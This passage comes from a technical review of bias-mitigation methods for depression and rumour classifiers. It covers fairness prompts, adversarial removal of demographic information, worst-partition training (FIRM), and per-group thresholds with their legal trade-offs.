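The fairness instructions did not help when results were compared by race. With one example, balanced accuracy was 0.84 for African American participants, 0.68 to 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.65 to 0.67 for white participants, whichever prompt the researchers used. With five examples, the instructions raised the study's score for African American and white participants from 0.80 to 0.86, but balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.74 for African American participants and from 0.67 to 0.62 for white participants. The list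 of signs may be part of the problem. In the Facebook study by Rai and colleagues, use of first-person pronouns rose with depression only among white users, so telling a model to look for them could introduce a racial difference that the fairness instructions would then have to correct.

Changing the model did more than changing the prompt. GPT-4o-mini with one example and a plain prompt found 74% of the depressed men and 81% of the depressed women, compared with 39% and 53% for Mental-RoBERTa with the ordinary loss, but it raised many more false alarms. It also took 0.68 seconds per interview, about 270 times as long as Mental-RoBERTa. That difference would matter to a platform that scans millions of posts, but not to a clinic.

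*Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study of prompts. Mental health datasets rarely record the writer's demographics, so the researchers added a label to the prompt, such as "Given the post from a Black female youth". They made 60 versions of each text, with labels for gender, race, age, religion, nationality and sexuality and for combinations of these. In the paper's illustration, a model's explanation for its verdict includes "the additional stressors of being Black, female, and young".

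They then tested four kinds of fairness instruction on three of their eight datasets. The table shows GPT-4's scores on a measure that combines how much recall and false positive rates vary between the labels. A lower score means fairer results.

| Instruction | Stress | Interpersonal risk | Wellness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 32.4 | 25.2 |
| Check the answer for bias and adjust it | 31.6 | 28.2 | 20.6 |
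| Ignore demographic information | 35.4 | 30.3 | 23.3 |
| Answer from another group's perspective | 36.2 | 29.5 | 23.9 |
| Consider how the answer might change for another group | 33.8 | 30.8 | 24.8 |

All four instructions reduced the gap, and F1 stayed the same or rose slightly, but the best one removed only about a sixth of the gap on the stress posts. On the same posts, MentalRoBERTa, a small fine-tuned model, had a gap of 8.0 and an F1 of 77.5, compared with an F1 of 73.4 for GPT-4 without examples. Wang and colleagues credit its training on mental health text, but that cannot be the whole reason, because MentalBERT had the same kind of training and a gap of 32.9, while an ordinary RoBERTa had a gap of 10.8.

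The main weakness of the test is that it identifies groups only by labels. All 60 versions of a post have the same correct answer and, apart from the label, the same words. The whole gap therefore comes from the model's reaction to the label, and a developer could remove the gap by leaving the label out. The instructions are useful where a system has to know who the user is, as a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might. Like other counterfactual tests, this one provides little evidence about whether a model misreads how people in some group write.

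Results for model-generated text are even harder to apply to classifiers. *Mental Health Equity in LLMs* reports that role-play and explicit instructions to reduce bias, combined with examples from a bias test, cut bias by 66% to 94% in four models' answers about mental health. The study scored the tone and content of those answers, but a model that writes about two groups in the same tone may still miss depression more often in one of them.

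Another approach changes the examples in the prompt. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares eight prompt-based methods on GPT-4o-mini, one of which takes every example from the disadvantaged group and gives half of them the favourable label. Such prompts can balance only a few groups at a time, since five examples cannot cover every combination of gender and race. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) note in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* that fairness prompts can have inconsistent effects, partly because models are sensitive to wording, and that a developer whose prompt fails can only try to fix it by trial and error.

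### Removing group information from the model

Adversarial training tries to make a classifier unable to tell which group a writer belongs to. The model has three parts. An encoder turns the text into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict the label, and an adversary uses them to guess the group. Training improves the adversary's guesses while it changes the encoder to make those guesses fail. For the encoder and the classifier, the objective is:

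minimise L(label) − λ × L(group)

L(label) is the classifier's loss, L(group) is the adversary's loss, and λ sets how strongly the encoder is trained against the adversary. If the adversary does no better than chance, the developer may conclude that the group information is gone.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that this conclusion can be wrong. They trained models on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. Neither task is inherently related to race, gender or age, and the data were balanced, so guessing the group at random would be right half the time. After adversarial training, they froze the encoder and trained a new program, the attacker, to guess the group from the encoder's output.

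| Task | Group | Attacker without adversarial training | Attacker after it | Task accuracy without it | Task accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

In the sentiment task the adversary was right only 49.0% of the time, which looks like complete success, but a fresh attacker with exactly the same design reached 56.0%. On tweets that had played no part in the training, it reached 59.7%. Larger adversaries, several adversaries at once and higher values of λ all reduced the leak to some extent, and none closed it. Above λ = 5, the model stopped learning the main task. (The race labels came from software that used location and wording, so they mostly reflect dialect.)

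Depression poses a further problem because it is correlated with gender. Suppose a group has equal numbers of women and men, and 10% of the women and 5% of the men are depressed. An attacker could use a perfect classifier's predictions to guess gender correctly 52.5% of the time, by guessing "woman" for everyone flagged and "man" for everyone else. Removing every trace of gender would therefore force the classifier to make mistakes. It could also remove useful signs of depression. In the Twitter data, women used more first-person pronouns than men, so an adversary trained to detect gender would push the encoder to ignore these words, even though they also helped to identify depression among white users.

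In rumour detection, removing one kind of group information has sometimes made other gaps larger. *Two Birds with One Stone* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) and *Equal Truth* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) both include in their comparisons EANN, an older model that uses an adversary to remove information about a post's topic. Both papers measure a gap as the largest difference between any two groups in the share of items flagged. The table gives the 2025 figures, in percentage points.

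| Gap between | English, BERT | English, EANN | Chinese, BERT | Chinese, EANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 42.3 | 34.2 | 55.6 | 40.3 |
| Platforms | 86.7 | 88.6 | 49.9 | 54.1 |
| Verified and unverified authors | 37.2 | 41.4 | 18.3 | 15.4 |

EANN narrowed the gap between topics, but the gap between platforms widened in both languages and the gap between authors widened in English. The same pattern appeared in the 2024 experiments on English data, probably because a model without access to the topic relies more on its remaining cues, such as a platform's style. The increases were only 2 to 4 points, and the author gap narrowed in Chinese, so these results don't establish a general rule, but they are a reason to measure gaps across several kinds of group.

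### Learning without group labels

Fake news datasets seldom include group labels, so developers usually cannot use a loss function that needs them. Chen and colleagues designed FIRM, a method that automatically looks for groups on which a classifier performs poorly. It starts from an ordinary trained classifier and alternates between two steps.

1. Search for the worst partition. The method freezes the classifier and trains a small network to split the training texts into two or three subsets, choosing the split on which the classifier does worst and most unevenly.
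2. Retrain on that partition. The method then adjusts the classifier to lower its loss on all the subsets and to make the losses more equal.

In both steps the quantity is the same in form:

sum of the subsets' losses + λ × variance of the subsets' losses

The search step maximises the sum of the subset losses plus λ times their variance, and the retraining step minimises it. If the classifier has a loss of 0.2 on one subset and 0.8 on the other, the sum is 1.0 and the variance is 0.09. With λ = 5, the value for the Chinese data, the total is 1.45. If both losses were 0.5, the total would be 1.0, so the variance penalty favours even performance.

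The search step needs a different loss from the retraining step, because the total cross-entropy over all the texts is the same however the network divides them. In the search step, FIRM instead measures how well the classifier's internal representation separates true and false items within each subset. It also keeps the bad partitions from earlier rounds, so that fixing one weakness does not bring back another.

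The 2024 paper added the method to four existing classifiers and tested them on FineFake, an English dataset. Each cell shows the result before and after adding the method.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Topic gap | Platform gap | Author gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.6 → 75.7 | 41.9 → 29.5 | 86.9 → 79.8 | 36.0 → 28.5 |
| DualEmo (uses emotional cues) | 74.4 → 77.5 | 35.5 → 30.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 | 42.9 → 40.0 |
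| EANN (removes topic information) | 75.5 → 78.7 | 34.7 → 35.9 | 89.8 → 78.0 | 39.8 → 32.6 |
| MDFEND (specialises by topic) | 76.2 → 78.3 | 40.3 → 30.2 | 98.4 → 80.0 | 44.6 → 33.6 |

Accuracy rose in every case, and every gap narrowed except EANN's topic gap. In the 2025 experiments on English data, BERT with FIRM was 81.1% accurate, compared with 77.7% for a fine-tuned GPT-4o and 78.2% for a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and it had smaller gaps than either. Giving FIRM the true topic, platform and author labels instead of letting it search produced similar gaps and a lower accuracy of 78.8%.

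Like the regularized loss, a variance penalty can encourage a model to do worse on the easier subset. In the example with λ = 5, raising the lower loss from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the total from 1.45 to 1.41. Accuracy improved in these tests, which suggests that this was not the main effect, but Chen and colleagues report that accuracy falls when λ is too large.

The search may also find something other than a social group. A worst-case partition tends to collect items that the classifier gets wrong, and some of those count as errors only because they are mislabeled. In a depression dataset, where random controls include depressed people who never said so, the method could train the classifier to fit those mistaken labels.

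Nobody has tested FIRM on gender, race or region, so how much it helps people in these groups is unknown. The groups in its tests are topics, platforms and authors' verification status, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that widely used rumour datasets contain no legally protected characteristics. FIRM might help readers in an under-represented region, since it held up better than competing methods when the researchers left some platforms or topics out of the training data.

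The gains are also hard to interpret because fairness was measured by demographic parity, and the share of rumours differs greatly between groups in these data. In the English set, 76% of the Reddit items were rumours, so a perfect classifier would flag 76% of them. If one of the news agencies in the set published no rumours, that classifier would have a platform gap of at least 76 points. FIRM's gap was 77.3 in 2025. A much larger gap, such as MDFEND's 92.1, suggests that a classifier exaggerates the difference between platforms, but pushing the gap towards zero would require it to miss rumours on Reddit or flag accurate agency reports. Comparing recall and false positive rates for each platform would show whether a gap comes from classification errors or from real differences in the share of rumours.

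Even the true difference is uncertain, because the 2024 paper lists 6,402 of FineFake's 16,909 items as rumours and the 2025 paper lists 9,407.

### Separate thresholds

A developer can also change the score threshold for a flag without retraining the model. Hardt and colleagues showed how to set a separate threshold for each group. Their method needs only a sample of people with their scores, group and true condition, so it works without access to the model's internals.

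Take the earlier example of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and suppose the classifier flags everyone who scores 0.50 or more.

| Group and threshold | Depressed, flagged | Not depressed, flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, 0.50 | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Men, 0.50 | 30 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 60% | 4% | 44% |
| Men, 0.40 | 35 of 50 | 57 of 950 | 70% | 6% | 38% |
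| Men, 0.30 | 40 of 50 | 114 of 950 | 80% | 12% | 26% |

Lowering the men's threshold to 0.30 gives both sexes a recall of 80%, which satisfies equal opportunity. It finds ten more depressed men and flags 76 more men without depression.

Equalized odds is more demanding, since it also requires equal false positive rates. The method that Hardt and colleagues propose can require randomizing some decisions. If the developer applies the 0.30 threshold to a random two-thirds of the men and the 0.40 threshold to the rest, the men's false positive rate is 10% and their recall is about 77%. The developer then has to lower the women's recall from 80% to 77% by randomly changing some of their verdicts, which misses three more depressed women without helping any men. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in such losses of accuracy, because they fall on the organisation that uses the classifier and give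 it a reason to collect data that work better for everyone. In depression screening, though, the losses also fall on the women whose cases the classifier misses.

Whether the trade-off in the table is worthwhile depends on what happens after the model flags someone. Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, studied models that use questionnaires and health data rather than text. The clinicians on their project prioritized equal recall because a doctor can correct a false alarm during care, whereas a person the model misses may get no care. Dang and colleagues compared five remedies, including their own threshold adjustment, and concluded that these can reduce bias but that no single model was fairest everywhere. The clinicians' reasoning is weaker for a social media platform, where a flag may lead to a message to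 a relative instead of an appointment.

Changing the threshold cannot improve a model's ability to distinguish positive from negative cases. Llama-3B, for example, ranked true and false Arabic claims almost at random, so any threshold that catches 80% of the false claims would also flag nearly 80% of the true ones. A separate threshold for a poorly covered language can correct for fake news scores that are consistently too high or too low, but it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

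Small groups also make thresholds unreliable. The DAIC-WOZ data include three depressed Hispanic participants, so a threshold that gives 67% recall for that group is just below the second-highest of their three scores. Three different participants would probably produce a different threshold.

### Using a person's race or gender to decide

Separate thresholds require the system to treat people differently because of their group. In the table above, a man who scores 0.35 is flagged and a woman who scores 0.45 is not, although the model gives her a higher probability of depression. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes the legal side of this objection. American employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, which includes decisions explicitly based on a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, in which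 a neutral rule harms one group more without good reason. Separate thresholds reduce disparate impact by doing something close to disparate treatment, and whether that is legal is disputed. Other laws apply to health screening and content moderation, so the answer may differ there.

A common compromise, used by the worst-group loss, is to use group labels during training but not when the classifier makes decisions. Lipton and colleagues argue that this can be less fair than separate thresholds, because the model can infer the group from other features. They simulated a company that had hired people purely on work experience. Men had more experience on average, and women tended to have longer hair. A method that aimed for equal hiring rates without using gender in its decisions learned to favour long hair. It rejected some short-haired women whom the original rule would have hired, and accepted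 some long-haired men.

Texts contain many features that could play the role of hair length, such as "my husband", a dialect word or a favourite band. A depression classifier that learns to flag women less readily would also become less likely to flag a depressed man who writes about his husband. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for any chosen gap in flagging rates, separate thresholds for each group are at least as accurate as such a group-blind rule. Separate thresholds also keep the order within each group, so no one is flagged while someone in the same group with a higher score is not.

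Using a separate threshold for each group works only if the system knows each person's group. Software that guessed race and gender from tweets was wrong for about one person in six, and the system would apply the wrong threshold after each wrong guess. People who fit none of the listed categories would have no threshold of their own.

Xian and colleagues propose a method for closed models such as GPT-4o, whose internal workings outsiders cannot change. The method does not need the writer's group label when classifying a text. To apply it to depression and gender, a developer would ask the model three questions about each text: whether the writer is depressed, whether the writer is a man or a woman if depressed, and the same if not depressed. The developer would then use the model's probabilities for each answer to train a small classifier with a fairness constraint, on examples that do have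 group labels. Xian and colleagues tested the method with four language models on five datasets, including short biographies and online comments, and report good accuracy for a given level of fairness. They did not test it on depression or fake news.

The method avoids retraining the model and the guesswork of writing fairness prompts, but it works only if the supplier reveals the model's probabilities. When the paper appeared, OpenAI's interface gave GPT-4o's probabilities for only the 20 most likely words. The objection to using gender also remains, because the classification of a person who never stated a gender would depend partly on the gender the model predicted.
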